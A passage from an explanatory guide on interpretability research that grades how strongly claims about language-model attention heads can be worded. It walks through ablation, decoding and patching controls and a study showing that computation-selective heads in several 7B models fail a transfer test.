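Each *g* has an absolute cosine of only about 0.71 with each *f*, so a person could label the four features differently. But both pairs span the same plane, so removing that plane from the state has the same effect whichever pair defines it. A claim about the plane would still hold after retraining, but a claim about $f_1$ alone might not.

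Moving to features is worthwhile when a head or subspace mixes things the claim distinguishes. Marks and colleagues could remove a classifier's use of gender while keeping its use of profession only by ablating features, although their comparison somewhat favoured features. A researcher who uses features should repeat the search with a second autoencoder and report how much of the effect is left unexplained because of reconstruction error.

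### A ladder of claims

The strength of the wording matters as much as the size of the unit. Here are five claims about a hypothetical head, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head is more active on questions about time | A measured association | Length, topic or wording could explain it |
| Decodability | A classifier can read the operation from the head's output | Success on new prompts with balanced wording and answers | Whether the model uses the information |
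| Intervention effect | Zeroing the head makes the right answer less likely | Ablation or patching at stated positions | Whether similar damage elsewhere would do the same |
| Specific contribution | Zeroing it does more harm than zeroing matched heads, and more than on other tasks | Matched controls and control tasks, on held-out prompts | What the head computes |
| Mechanistic role | The head tells later layers whether to add or subtract | Predictions that rival explanations get wrong | Whether the role extends to other prompts and models |

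Decoding a property from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues note that models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. An intervention shows whether changing a site affects the model's behavior, but a component can affect behavior without having a particular role in the task. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online guide to evaluating such claims, compares such a component to a factory's power line, which isn't part of any manufacturing process even though cutting it stops production.

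The guide recommends a double dissociation, a test from the study of brain injuries, to show that a circuit makes a specific contribution and doesn't just have an effect. Ablating circuit A should damage task A and spare task B, and ablating circuit B should do the reverse. Testing only circuit A doesn't rule out that task A is simply more fragile. The results for language and formal reasoning in Han and colleagues' table come close to a double dissociation, because ablating each group of neurons mainly damages its own kind of task. Another page of the guide, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5*, calls for at least two ablation methods and classifies a result from only one as partly controlled.

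The last step is the hardest, because a specific effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose song is disrupted at once when one brain region is silenced but recovers after permanent damage to that region. The immediate failure partly reflects the shock to other regions, so it is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. In a language model, the researcher should state what operation the component is thought to perform and work out which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. A full account of a mechanism must also show how the components depend on each other.

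### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a head's output specifies the operation for later layers to perform, that output should have the same effect in another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five families of computation (arithmetic, comparisons, number properties, dates and clock times), with factual questions as a control.

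The heads first had to pass three checks that are more common. Quirke zeroed each head at every position and looked for heads whose removal damaged one family more than any other. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, including the factual questions, the top five heads had a clearly selective effect. In the second check, a simple classifier could identify the family from the selected heads' outputs with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. For the third, Quirke zeroed a head and then restored its normal output, either at the prompt's tokens or at the answer's. If restoring it at the prompt's tokens repairs the damage, the head has its effect before the model starts to answer.

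The transfer test copies a head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that needs a different operation. Suppose the target asks for the time 2 hours before 7:00, and the source asks for the time 2 hours after 7:00. If the head carries the operation, the patch should move the answer from 5:00 towards 9:00. But 9:00 could also become more likely for other reasons, which the controls are meant to detect:

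| Source prompt | What it shares with the original source | If 9:00 rises just as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour before 10:00 (same answer) | The answer, but not the operation | The head may carry the answer |
| 3 hours before 8:00 (same computation as the target) | The format, but neither the operation nor the answer | The head may carry general context |
| The target prompt itself | Nothing that should change the result | The patching code has an error |

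Clock times in Qwen initially looked promising. Zeroing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the source answer by 1.209 nats, but this doesn't show a successful transfer, because the same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats.

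Quirke describes this control in two ways. In the glossary, the source and target request the same operation, as in the table above. The protocol appendix could instead mean that the original source is reworded, in which case an equal rise would be expected from a head that carries addition. Wrong answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely, so the patch had a broad effect, which supports Quirke's interpretation under either reading.

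A second apparent success failed the same-answer control. A group of directions in another Qwen head seemed to carry the choice between largest and smallest. Adding this signal at a later layer raised the source answer by 0.222 nats, but sources with the same answer and a different computation had a similar effect. The intervention changed no answers on ten questions where the model was nearly undecided.

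Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed all three earlier checks and went through the transfer test. None transferred the computation; the effect was broad in three cases and close to zero or negative in five. The eight results are not independent, because they come from five combinations of model and family, and two are sets that include heads also tested alone. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations. Each family had only 25 questions from fixed templates, and the head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals and corrections for multiple testing.

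The failures also don't prove that the heads carry no operation. Every other head can still read the word "before" in the target prompt, so one patched head may be unable to override it. Quirke had mixed success in showing that the method can detect a real signal. A known task direction raised success on comparison questions from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task. In a tiny model trained to add and subtract, a direction could override the requested operation in one of three training runs.

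### Three wordings of one result

The Qwen result on clock times can be worded in three ways:

- Too strong: "Head 0 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B decides whether to add or subtract times."
- Too weak: "Some heads in Qwen2.5-7B are associated with questions about time."
- Correct: "On 25 templated questions about clock times, zeroing five selected heads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every position lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for five other kinds of question. The leading head acts mainly at the prompt's tokens. Patching its output into another prompt gave no evidence that it carries the choice between addition and subtraction."

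The transfer test did not support the mechanistic role in the first version. The second describes a correlation, although Quirke intervened on the heads and compared several kinds of question. The third specifies the model, units, operation, positions and comparison, so another researcher could repeat the test. "Specific to time" would still overstate the result, because the 0.486 nats of damage elsewhere is more than a quarter of the main effect.
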